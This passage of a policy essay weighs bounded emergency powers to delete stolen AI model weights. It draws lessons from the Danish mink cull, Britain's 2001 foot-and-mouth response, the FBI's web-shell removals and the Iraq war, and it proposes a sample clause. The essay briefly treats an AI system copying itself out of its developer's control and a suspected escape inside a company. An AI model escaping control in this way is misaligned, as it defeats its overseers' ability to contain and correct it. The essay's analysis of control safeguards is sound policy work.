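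But the World Health Organization counted only 12 people with Cluster 5, all from samples taken in September. Another 202 people had caught different variants associated with mink. Several outside scientists who looked at the data thought the warning about vaccines was premature. On 19 November the Danish health ministry said that Cluster 5 had very probably died out.

The alarm was therefore wrong about Cluster 5, the variant that caused most of the fear. The concern about the farms was better founded, since the virus had reached more than 200 of them and was still spreading despite the controls. The institute based its advice on more than Cluster 5. An uncontrolled reservoir of infected animals could have produced another variant, and nobody can say what would have happened if the healthy herds had lived.

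Danish law allowed the authorities to kill infected herds and others close to them, but not healthy herds farther away. Officials still phoned farmers and, following a script, told them the authorities would clear their farms if they did not cooperate. On 10 November Frederiksen admitted in parliament that the legal basis was missing and apologised. Her agriculture minister resigned the following week. Parliament did not pass a law to cover the cull until late December, when almost all the mink were dead.

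A commission of inquiry led by Judge Michael Kistrup reported in June 2022 that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known the legal basis was missing. It strongly criticised senior civil servants. Parliament reprimanded her but did not seek to impeach her.

These events partly resemble Gross's model, in which officials break the law in an emergency and then ask the public to approve. Denmark had the apology, the later law and the political penalty. But Gross also requires officials to be open about breaking the law, and Danish officials told the farmers that they had to obey. A farmer who knew the order was unlawful could have refused and asked a court to decide while the animals were still alive.

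The cull was effectively irreversible. Early in 2021 the government and several other political parties agreed on compensation of up to about 19 billion kroner, roughly $3 billion. Denmark allowed mink farming again from 2023, but almost nobody went back to it.

Even so, the number of dead animals overstates the permanent loss. Farmers kill most of their mink for fur each November anyway and keep a smaller group for breeding. The cull also killed the breeding animals, which ended the industry. The authorities could have acted less drastically by letting farmers take the year's pelts, killing infected and nearby herds as the law allowed, and isolating and testing the remaining breeding animals while laboratories studied the variant. The virus might still have reached some of those animals, but the authorities could then have killed them lawfully.

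The government also restricted travel and closed some services in seven municipalities in northern Jutland, where the Cluster 5 cases were. These measures were reversible, and the government ended most of them about two weeks later, but the mink farmers lost their businesses.

### Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic

The Danish case shows the danger of taking an irreversible step too soon, but Britain's clearest mistake in 2001 was waiting too long to take a reversible one.

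Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs that rarely harms people. On 20 February 2001 vets confirmed it in pigs at an abattoir in Essex. Infected sheep had already passed through markets in the north of England, and more than 50 farms had the disease before anyone knew of the first case. The government restricted the areas around known infections and banned exports, but dealers went on moving animals elsewhere until it stopped livestock movements across the country on 23 February.

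By the time the epidemic ended in the autumn, vets had recorded 2,026 infected farms in Great Britain. Epidemiologists later estimated that a national ban on 20 February would have reduced the epidemic by between a third and a half, or about 675 to 1,013 infected farms. The government could have lifted the ban within days if the Essex outbreak had proved to be isolated.

The estimate comes from models of how the disease would have spread, and it assumes that farmers would have obeyed an earlier ban and that officials would otherwise have acted as they did. It also benefits from hindsight, since on 20 February officials knew of one small cluster, and a national ban would have stopped a large industry. When the disease escaped from a laboratory site in Surrey in August 2007, the government banned movements nationally as soon as it confirmed the first case, and only eight farms became infected.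 The 2007 outbreak was easier to stop because infected sheep had not already passed through markets, but the immediate ban shows that officials thought the earlier delay had been a mistake.

The dispute over irreversible steps was about killing herds on farms next to infected ones. Many of these herds were healthy. From late March 2001, the government aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48. This policy, known as the contiguous cull, followed advice from modelling teams, who predicted that the disease would otherwise keep spreading faster than vets could find it.

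Some veterinary scientists think the cull of neighbouring farms was unnecessary. Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor argued in 2006 that the models rested on poor data and that the epidemic was already coming under control before the policy could have had much effect. They credited the movement ban and faster killing on infected farms. In 2009, Michael Tildesley and colleagues, who included some of the original modellers, found in new simulations that killing animals on neighbouring farms did reduce the total number of farms that lost their livestock, even though vets had tended to reach the lowest-risk neighbours first.

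Culling neighbouring farms would have to prevent many infections to be justified, because every unnecessary cull is a certain loss. Suppose officials kill the animals on ten neighbouring farms, two of which would otherwise have become infected and would each have infected one more. The cull destroys ten herds, including two that would have died anyway, to save two others. If each of the two would instead have led to infections on ten more farms, the same cull saves 20. Modellers and vets disagreed mainly about how many farms each infection would eventually have reached, which depended on how well the other control measures were working.

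The evidence for an earlier movement ban is stronger than the evidence for culling neighbouring farms, because even the cull's critics thought the ban was essential. In that epidemic, the three-day delay in imposing the ban, which was reversible, probably did more harm than any shortage of irreversible measures. Officials had broad powers to kill animals and used them on thousands of farms, and about six million animals died.

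However, this only partly supports the reversible-only rule. Both sides in the dispute accepted that vets had to kill animals on infected farms quickly, and delays early in the epidemic helped the disease spread. Making vets wait for a judge before each of those culls would have made the epidemic worse. In the overnight theft example, an infected farm is like a machine with a confirmed stolen copy, and a neighbouring farm is like a machine that might have one. The case for permanent action was strong for infected farms but disputed for their neighbours.

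The movement ban would have done little harm had it lasted only a few days, but it also did permanent harm as it dragged on. Farmers could not move animals to fresh grazing or to market, and the government paid for the slaughter of roughly two million that were short of food or space, most of which did not have the disease. That was almost half as many animals as the disease-control culls killed.

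### The FBI and the infected mail servers

The FBI took a much narrower irreversible step in April 2021. That January, hackers had begun using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that organisations use to run their own email servers. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March and blamed a group backed by the Chinese government. Many victims' servers still had a web shell, a small program that let the hackers return and run commands, and installing the fixes did not remove it.

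On 9 April a federal magistrate judge in Houston approved a warrant for the FBI to enter hundreds of these servers across the United States. The owners had not consented, and the FBI did not have to tell them first. Agents used the hackers' passwords to reach each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete only that file. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, and the FBI tried to contact the owners afterwards.

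The alarm was right, because investigators could see the web shells on the servers. The deletion was formally irreversible, but the agents had kept a copy and no honest owner would want the file back, so the permanent loss was close to zero if the command worked as intended. An error could still have damaged somebody's email, so it mattered that the FBI did nothing except delete a known file. It did not install Microsoft's fix or look for other programs the hackers might have left behind, so some servers probably stayed at risk.

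Some lawyers worried about the precedent. The warrant relied on a 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure that lets one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. Critics thought a search warrant was an odd basis for changing the contents of a stranger's computer, and that secret entry would be easy to extend to less clear cases. The FBI has since used the method again. In January 2025 the Justice Department said agents had removed another group's malicious software from more than 4,000 computers, after testing the command to make sure it changed nothing else.

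This resembles the problem at 05:40, with two important differences. If the engineers could find the stolen weights, they could act like the FBI and delete only those files, leaving the customer's records safe. They would need to wipe the whole disk only if the thief had hidden or encrypted the copy so that nobody could tell it from the other files.

The FBI also had more time than the officer. It got its warrant 38 days after Microsoft published the fixes, and she has about two hours. The operation is good evidence that a government can delete something on a private computer without causing much harm, but we can learn little from it about whether officials could prepare such an operation overnight. Requiring a court's approval would help her only if a judge could give it within those two hours.

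### The claim that waiting was riskier

Before it invaded Iraq in March 2003, the American government argued that inaction was the more dangerous choice, as critics of the reversible-only rule do. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". In October, President George W. Bush told Americans that they could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Three days before the invasion, he again said that inaction would be far riskier.

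The argument depended on Iraq having chemical and biological weapons and an active programme to build nuclear ones. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

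A reversible step was already under way, as United Nations weapons inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the nuclear inspectors said they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said he needed months to finish. Supporters of the war answered that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and that troops could not wait in the desert indefinitely. The first point was reasonable, but with more time the inspectors could at least have improved a very uncertain estimate of Iraq's weapons.

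The argument about inaction may still be valid, and the same arithmetic justified an early movement ban in 2001. But the war shows how a very large feared loss can make weak evidence look sufficient. Officials who use the argument to justify a permanent step should therefore have to show separately that the danger is real, that the step would stop it, and that a reversible step already under way would not.

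### What so few cases can support

| Response | Was the alarm right? | Could anyone undo the response? | Reversible alternative at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Probably greatly overstated | Mostly, within 18 days | The order was itself reversible |
| Danish mink cull (2020) | Partly, but wrong about Cluster 5 | No | Isolating and testing healthy breeding animals |
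| British movement ban (2001) | Yes | Yes, though a long ban led to welfare culls | The ban was itself reversible, but late |
| British cull of neighbouring farms (2001) | Yes, though the need for the cull is disputed | No | An earlier movement ban |
| FBI deletion of web shells (2021) | Yes | In effect, because agents kept copies | Warning the owners, which had left hundreds of servers infected |
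| Invasion of Iraq (2003) | No | No | Continued inspections |

Nobody could calculate a rate of false alarms from these cases. The table covers only five emergencies, because the two British responses were to the same epidemic. If two of the five alarms were false, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 percent to about 85 percent, even if the five were a random sample of all emergencies. They are not a random sample, because people remember emergencies that ended in a scandal, an inquiry or a war, so a list of famous cases will contain too many mistakes. An official who acted correctly and prevented a disaster may leave no record to study.

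The cases also differ too much to average. A virus has no intentions, the hackers in 2021 could respond to what the FBI did, and a war kills people on a scale that no order about software does. None of the cases involved stolen model weights. The June 2026 order is closest in subject, but it restricted a model that was still in house, where a reversible step is usually enough.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Danish officials had healthy herds killed even though the law protected them, so officials can't always be relied on to respect legal limits in a crisis. The web shells case and the killing of infected herds in 2001 suggest that some irreversible steps are safe enough to order quickly. Reversible orders can also do harm. The June order deprived Anthropic's customers of a product for 18 days, and the government kept a hold over the company afterwards.

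The cases also weakly suggest a pattern. The permanent steps that turned out best were aimed at something officials had already confirmed, such as an infected herd or a web shell. The steps that people most regret or dispute went beyond confirmed targets, to healthy mink, neighbouring farms and a country whose weapons nobody had found. The comparison of expected losses predicts this, since p is high for a confirmed target and the loss from destroying it is usually low. But the pattern comes from a handful of examples and probably has exceptions.

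Records of ordinary alarms, including those that officials or companies dismissed, would be better evidence. OpenAI's staff had two such alarms before the attack on Hugging Face, and they became public only because the attack followed. A legislature could require companies and agencies to log every alarm, what they did about it and what it turned out to be. After a few years, officials would know roughly how often an alarm like the one at 01:00 is real.

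## How an exception could be bounded

Officials' permanent steps worked best when aimed at a target they had already confirmed, such as an infected herd or a web shell. A written exception would try to limit officials to such targets. A legislature could also use the exception's conditions to settle the questions that Lisa Klaassen and Frazier say are still open: who may order a step, what it may do and when. Each condition would prevent some mistake or abuse, but most would also take minutes that the officer at 05:40 can't easily spare.

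### A closed list of acts and models

A closed list names every irreversible act that an order may contain and forbids the rest. The AI Kill Switch Act has an open list, since an order "may include" the steps it lists and perhaps others. For stolen weights, legislators could allow only the deletion of a copy on an identified machine. They would leave out destroying chips and deleting the owner's original, because neither removes a copy held elsewhere.

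This stops officials from finding new uses for the power. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with wide latitude to shut down models could censor companies whose models produce content it dislikes. An official who may only delete stolen copies can't do that. The list doesn't slow the response to an emergency, but its drafters will fail to foresee something. An official facing an unforeseen emergency could take only reversible steps, or could break the law openly and ask for approval, as Gross proposes.

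Legislators also have to decide how dangerous a model must be for the exception to apply. The Cato article argues that the threshold should be as clear-cut as possible, and points to a draft that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers. That draft set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The House bill sets it at ten deaths or $100 million. Either threshold is easy to apply after a disaster, but at 05:40 the stolen model has hurt nobody, and the officer would have to predict whether it will cause that much harm.

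An independent evaluator could make that prediction in advance by testing models and publishing a list of those whose theft could cause harm on that scale. The officer would then only have to check whether the model is on the list. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, treats the evaluator and the power to act as separate problems. A government that lacks the power uses emergency laws that don't fit the situation, and its orders aren't based on test results if it has no credible evaluator. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests giving AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI a formal role in crises.

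Such a list would miss any model stolen before testing, and unreleased models give a thief the longest lead. Developers would therefore have to submit models for testing well before release.

### Showing that nothing reversible will work

The exception stays small only if officials must show that reversible steps have failed or can't work in the time left. Engineers can show failure with a log of a data transfer restarting after each interruption. They can calculate the time left by dividing the data still to be sent by the speed of the connection. A court can later check the log and the calculation, but it can't check an official's impression that the matter was urgent.

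Trying an interruption takes a few minutes and may alert the thief, who could switch to a faster line. The law therefore has to accept a reasoned finding that no reversible step can work, even if nobody has tried one. Officials could stretch such a finding more easily than a log of attempted steps.

Officials may also have caused the emergency themselves. If the officer ignored the alarm at 01:00, her delay may be the reason reversible steps no longer work at 05:40. International law does not let a country plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. Under a similar rule for AI emergencies, the public would suffer for the officer's delay, so it would be better to allow the deletion and hold her to account afterwards.

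### The *Caroline* test

On the night of 29 December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels on an island on the Canadian side. At least one American died. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the U.S. secretary of state, wrote that Britain could justify the attack only by showing a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still start from this phrase when they argue about whether a country may strike before an enemy does.

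Webster also listed what Britain would have to prove, and his list is more useful here than the famous phrase. Each item has a counterpart in the overnight theft:

| What Webster asked Britain to show | What the officer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Warning the people on board was impracticable or useless | The hosting company does not answer, or will not act |
| The force could not wait for daylight | The police and an ordinary court hearing would come too late |
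| It could not separate the innocent from the guilty | Engineers cannot tell the stolen copy from the customer's files |
| Seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough | Isolating or encrypting the machine would not be enough |

Webster added that the force must have done nothing unreasonable or excessive. In an AI statute, his test would prevent officials from destroying more than they need to or acting against a distant danger. Writing down the answers would take an officer perhaps five minutes, because the officer needs them anyway.

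Daniel Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" would work badly if a legislature copied it word for word. An officer with two hours has time to deliberate, so on a literal reading she could not act until the last few minutes, when a wipe might fail. A better test would be whether there is time for the ordinary procedure.

The correspondence also shows why someone other than the party that acted should apply the test. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted Webster's principle in 1842 and then argued that Britain had met it. He said the current was too strong for the boats to tow the *Caroline* away, so the men had to burn it. He regretted that Britain had not explained and apologised sooner. Webster let the matter drop, and no judge ever decided whether Ashburton was right.

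### A judge by telephone

The FBI obtained a warrant before it deleted the web shells in 2021, but it had weeks to prepare. American federal rules already let a judge issue a warrant by telephone or email, so the question is how quickly a judge could issue one.

In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), police had taken blood from a suspected drunk driver without a warrant because the alcohol in his blood was disappearing. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat this as an automatic excuse for skipping a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts, who agreed in part, would have required a warrant whenever police could get one before a blood test was possible. He mentioned a Kansas county where judges had emailed warrants back in less than 15 minutes.

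A judge would take longer to understand a stolen AI model than a routine blood test. Thirty minutes is a reasonable guess if the judge is on call, has trained with the standard form and needs only to check the facts. It is far too short for a judge who has never heard of model weights.

A warrant makes it harder for an official to act on a pretext or a single alarmed phone call. But it is a weaker check than it sounds, because the judge hears only the government and will probably approve most requests made at six in the morning. The Cato article says the government should have to defend a shutdown before a judge, and it acknowledges that strict safeguards slow the response. A full hearing would take too long for any exception meant for a two-hour window. A quicker improvement would be to have a lawyer on call to argue for the absent owner of the data, which would add a few minutes.

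### Expiry and public review

Ackerman's proposal to require rising legislative majorities to renew emergency powers suits a suspension, which continues until somebody ends it. A deletion is over in seconds, so legislators would have nothing to vote down. The statute can still expire, as can a deletion order that nobody has carried out.

An order that lapses after 12 hours prevents officials from using it a week later, when the hosting company may have given the same machine to a different customer. A statute that lapses after three years makes the legislature review how officials have used the power. Neither limit delays officials during the emergency.

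A review afterwards also takes no time at 05:40, and it matters most when nobody outside the government knows why it acted. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, for example, criticizes the June order against Anthropic for having no independent review. A useful report would set out the evidence, how the window was calculated, what engineers tried first and what was on the disk. Some details would help another thief, so officials would need permission to withhold them for a while.

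Officials miss deadlines for reports, usually without consequence. The law could enforce the deadline by suspending the power until the report appears.

Chatham House recommends some of the same limits, including judicial boundaries and strict transparency, but it also wants a government's emergency powers to start automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Automatic triggers could work for the temporary restrictions it has in mind, but they would be a bad way to order a deletion, because an alarm like the one at 01:00 has about a 92 percent chance of being false.

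### Why no order should hand over the weights

If the law let officials take a company's model away for a week for safekeeping, the government could end up with a permanent copy. An official who has the disk can copy a terabyte in about 33 minutes at 500 megabytes a second, and nobody can later prove that she didn't. Yet the seizure would count as reversible by the tests used for a suspension, because the company gets its disk back and has lost only a week.

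Reversibility measures how much a mistaken order harms the company that receives it. To judge the danger of abuse, legislators also have to consider what a dishonest official could gain. By that measure, temporary seizure is worse than deletion because the government would have the model and could misuse it. A power to hold the weights temporarily would have offered the Pentagon a way around Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance.

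A no-acquisition rule would prevent anyone from using an emergency order to gain control of a model. An order could disable or delete weights, but it could not give them to the government, a rival company or anyone else except their owner, or make the owner run the model for officials. The rule takes no time to follow and removes most of the gain from declaring a false emergency. An official could still use an order to help a favoured company by harming its competitor.

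The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this, since the company keeps its own weights. But the text before the U.S. House of Representatives directs the secretary to verify compliance by means that include on-site inspection and "other forensic review". It does not forbid the inspectors to copy the weights, though one added sentence would.

Keeping the weights out of government hands would mainly make investigators' work harder. Police normally seize a suspect's computers as evidence, including any stolen weights on them. Engineers may also want to run an escaped system to learn what went wrong. They could do this on the developer's premises under court supervision, but that would be slower and depend on the developer's cooperation. A government that thinks it needs a company's model for defence can put the question to open debate in its legislature instead of using a safety order to get the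 model.

### Sealed backups

A forensic image is an exact copy of everything on a disk, including the remains of deleted files. Investigators also compute a fingerprint of it, a short number that would change if anybody altered the copy. An image makes a mistaken deletion reversible, because the customer's files can be restored from it. But the image also contains the stolen weights, so on its own it would break the no-acquisition rule.

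A sealed backup solves this by encrypting the image and dividing the key among several holders, so that no single holder can open it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this. Suppose the key is the number 7. A sloping line is chosen that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and each of three holders gets one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

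If each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of misusing a share or having it stolen, independently of the others, the chance that somebody can improperly open the backup that year is about 0.1 percent. The arrangement also survives the loss of one share, whereas a backup with a single key holder becomes permanently unreadable if that holder loses the key.

The U.S. government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, which would scramble telephone calls while letting investigators unscramble them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to block investigators' access, and the government later abandoned the plan. Two agencies would each have held half of every key, but both belonged to the executive branch, so the split gave little protection against a president who wanted the keys. A sealed backup should therefore have no more than one holder inside the executive.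 The others could be a court and a private trustee.

An opinion piece in CyberScoop cites the Clipper Chip as a reason to reject the AI Kill Switch Act, because a built-in way to shut systems down is also a way for attackers to break in. This objection is stronger against a permanent mechanism in every model than against a backup made only after an order, but the tools for entering a stranger's machine would also exist permanently. In 2017 somebody published hacking tools from the U.S. National Security Agency, and within weeks other hackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, which encrypted files on computers in British hospitals. An agency that keeps a program for encrypting other people's disks has to guard it as carefully as the model weights.

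At 05:40, sending a disk image over the network would take too long. Encrypting the disk in place avoids the transfer, because the encrypted disk serves as its own backup. A court can decide weeks later whether to return the key to the disk's owner or destroy it, which would effectively delete the data.

### How many people must agree

Klaassen and Frazier's question about who pulls the trigger is partly mathematical. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, described the mathematics in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must each decide whether to publish the discovery. Each honestly estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm. If any one of them can publish alone, the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate,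 so the group will publish too often even though nobody is reckless.

They recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by pooling what they know, holding a vote or leaving the decision to one agreed person.

Governments could soon be in a similar position. If the 2026 proposals became law, Homeland Security, California and the British secretary of state could each order a shutdown. The European Commission can already ask for a model's withdrawal. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, so one government's mistake can affect everybody.

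Suppose five bodies each examine a false alarm, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly believing it. If any one of them may act alone, the chance of a false order is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If two must agree, it falls to about 2 percent. Requiring agreement also means missing some real emergencies, especially if the bodies are slow. The table covers bodies with an 80 percent chance of recognising a real emergency in time and bodies with a 50 percent chance.

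| How many must agree | False order in a false alarm | Real emergency missed, prompt bodies (80 percent) | Real emergency missed, slow bodies (50 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 percent | 0.03 percent | 3 percent |
| Two | 2 percent | 0.7 percent | 19 percent |
| Three | 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 50 percent |
| All five | Almost never | 67 percent | 97 percent |

With invented losses for a few known copies, the better rule depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how quickly the bodies act. An unnecessary wipe adds 50 to the loss compared with a reversible step, and failing to wipe in a real emergency adds 650. If the alarm has a 10 percent chance of being true and the bodies are prompt, the expected loss is about 10 when one body can act alone and about 1.5 when two must agree. If the bodies are slow, those losses are about 12 and 13. If the bodies are slow and the alarm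 is 90 percent likely to be true, the expected loss is about 19 with one body and 110 with two.

Requiring two people to agree therefore makes sense only if both are on duty. It also means that a corrupt official would need an accomplice, an advantage these numbers don't include.

The 2 percent figure also assumes that the bodies err independently. They probably won't, because all five may rely on the same report from the same company. Suppose that in 4 percent of false alarms a misleading report fools everybody, and that each body otherwise has about a 1 percent chance of making its own mistake. Each is still wrong about 5 percent of the time, but the chance of a false order when two must agree rises to about 4 percent, and requiring three or even five signatures hardly lowers it. In Denmark, ministers and officials relied on the same laboratory's early tests of Cluster 5, so more signatures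 would not have helped much. A second signature is most useful if the signer has separate evidence, such as an inspection of the machine by her own engineers.

Some people distrust any such arrangement. Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for people's control over the software they use, wrote that nobody can trust even the most well-intentioned independent organisation to verify a kill switch. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to switch it off. That rule protects an honest user from a company or a government, but if someone stole a model's weights, only the thief could switch off the stolen copy.

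In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), the security researcher Gary McGraw dismisses the idea of placing outside evaluators within AI companies, comparing it to asking members of a cult to report objectively on the cult. If he is right, a developer's in-house evaluators should not provide the second signature. The people who confirm a theft should have no stake in the developer's reputation, although at 05:40 they will still depend on the developer's logs.

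### A sample clause

A short clause could combine these conditions:

1. The director may order engineers to delete a copy of a listed model's weights on a machine that the order identifies. The director may order no other irreversible act.
2. The director must first record evidence that:
   - the copy left its owner's control without the owner's consent, and the owner still has the original
   - the engineers know of no other complete copy outside the owner's control
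   - reversible steps, including encrypting the disk, have failed or cannot work before the copy spreads.
3. A judge must approve the order. If no judge answers within 30 minutes, the head of the independent evaluator may approve it.
4. The engineers must spare or save other people's data as far as time allows.
5. Nobody may use this power to obtain, run or transfer the weights. Any backup must stay sealed until a court decides who may open it.
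6. An unused order lapses after 12 hours. The director must notify the people it affected within three days and publish a report within 60. If the report is late, the director may issue no further orders until it appears.
7. The government must compensate anyone who loses data and had no part in the theft.

The wording "without the owner's consent" covers both a human thief and an AI system that copied itself out. A real statute would also need to define its terms and specify how it applies to machines in other countries, where the director's orders have no legal force.

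### The clause in three cases

**Stolen weights on one identified server.** This is the situation at 05:40, when the thief's second copy will be complete at about 07:40. If the disk holds one terabyte, the officer doesn't need the exception. Encrypting it takes about 33 minutes and is reversible, so the clause bars deletion. If the disk holds eight terabytes and the thief has hidden the weights among the other files, encryption takes almost four and a half hours. Many modern drives have a built-in erase command that takes seconds, so deletion could still work. The timetable might be:

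| Step | Minutes | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms from its logs that the file went to this machine and that its original is intact | 15 | 05:55 |
| Engineers interrupt the transfer, log the restarts and calculate how long encryption would take | 15 | 06:10 |
| The officer applies to the judge, who decides | 30 | 06:40 |
| Engineers save whatever other files they can identify | 20 | 07:00 |
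| Engineers erase the disk and check the result | 5 | 07:05 |

That leaves 35 minutes to spare. If no judge answered, the evaluator's head might need another 15 minutes, but the engineers would still finish in time. In 20 minutes they could save up to 150 gigabytes over a one-gigabit line, though that might not include the customer's records.

If the weights have been shared worldwide, the clause does not allow a deletion. The engineers know of other complete copies, so wiping one machine would destroy somebody's data and achieve almost nothing. If the developer published the weights itself, it also consented to the copies leaving its control. Officials would have to rely on reversible measures, such as blocking download sites and fixing the flaws that the model can exploit.

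The same condition would bar a deletion when there are two copies and officials can reach only one. Wiping that copy might slow the thief a little, so following the clause could mean losing some benefit, but officials can apply its test quickly.

**A suspected escape still inside one company.** The clause does not apply here either, because no copy has left the owner's control. The company can turn off its machines, and if it refuses, officials need an ordinary power to order a suspension. The company may still delete its own files without an order. If its staff then found that the system had put a copy on a rented server, the officer would be back in the first situation, but only after somebody had confirmed that the copy was there.

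### Ways the bounds could fail

Officials might ignore the conditions. Danish officials had healthy mink killed without legal authority. An American example is more troubling because the law had several of the features recommended here. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court for wiretaps in national security cases. The act let the attorney general begin surveillance at once in an emergency and seek the court's approval afterwards. Congress had also declared that the procedures set out in law were the only ones the government could use. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without the court's approval, and the program stayed outside the court's supervision until January 2007.

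Written limits were therefore not enough, even with a fast court and an emergency procedure. Some people whose help the agency needed did hesitate. According to press reports in 2006, the telephone company Qwest refused to hand over its customers' call records without court approval, while other companies cooperated. Congress later protected the cooperating companies from lawsuits, which taught them that helping was safe.

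An AI statute could apply this lesson by giving engineers and hosting companies legal protection only when they act on an order that a judge or the evaluator has approved. Engineers would then have a reason to ask for the approval, especially if they could look it up in a minute. Some limits don't depend on anyone's restraint. For example, an official who holds only one share of a sealed key can't open the backup alone, however frightened she is.

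Fear of AI could also lead a legislature to remove the limits quickly after a serious incident. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. No statute can prevent such a repeal, but legislators would have less reason for it if the power had already worked under its limits.

A narrow exception is also useless if officials have a wider power they can use for the same purpose. Export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, is one such power, so Congress would have to bar officials from using it to order deletions. Even then, the history of the wiretap law suggests that a determined administration would look for another way to order them.

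People can also stretch a definition while claiming to follow it. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration said the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to new kinds of enemy, and the next year it invaded Iraq. The House bill leaves a lot of room for this. Its "loss-of-control scenario" covers any case in which a system pursues an unintended goal outside testing, which could include an ordinary programming mistake. The secretary must also update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year, without a vote in Congress.

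The sample clause relies on facts such as a model's name on a published list, the developer's logs and the speed of a transfer, which are harder to reinterpret than words like "imminent". The word "copy" still needs a careful definition. A rival could train its own model on a better model's answers without taking any files, and a government that wanted to help a domestic company could call the rival's model a stolen copy. The definition should therefore cover only the original weights and modified versions of them. Disputes would remain about heavily modified models, and engineers could not settle those in an hour.

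The objection that the procedure is too slow is partly right. Following the clause takes about an hour, even if the engineers save no other data. With a connection ten times as fast, the thief could copy out the terabyte in about 13 minutes, before any judge, second official or engineer could act. Dropping the judge would save 30 minutes, which would help when the window is between about half an hour and an hour, but it would remove the main check on the officer in every other case.

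Practice could be an easier way to save time. Chatham House recommends regular scenario exercises and rapid-response teams of technical experts who work across borders. A judge, a duty officer and a developer's security team might halve the timetable by rehearsing it. Against a 13-minute theft, the only useful protection is one that acts without waiting for an order, such as software that blocks any unusually large transfer of model weights until somebody approves it.
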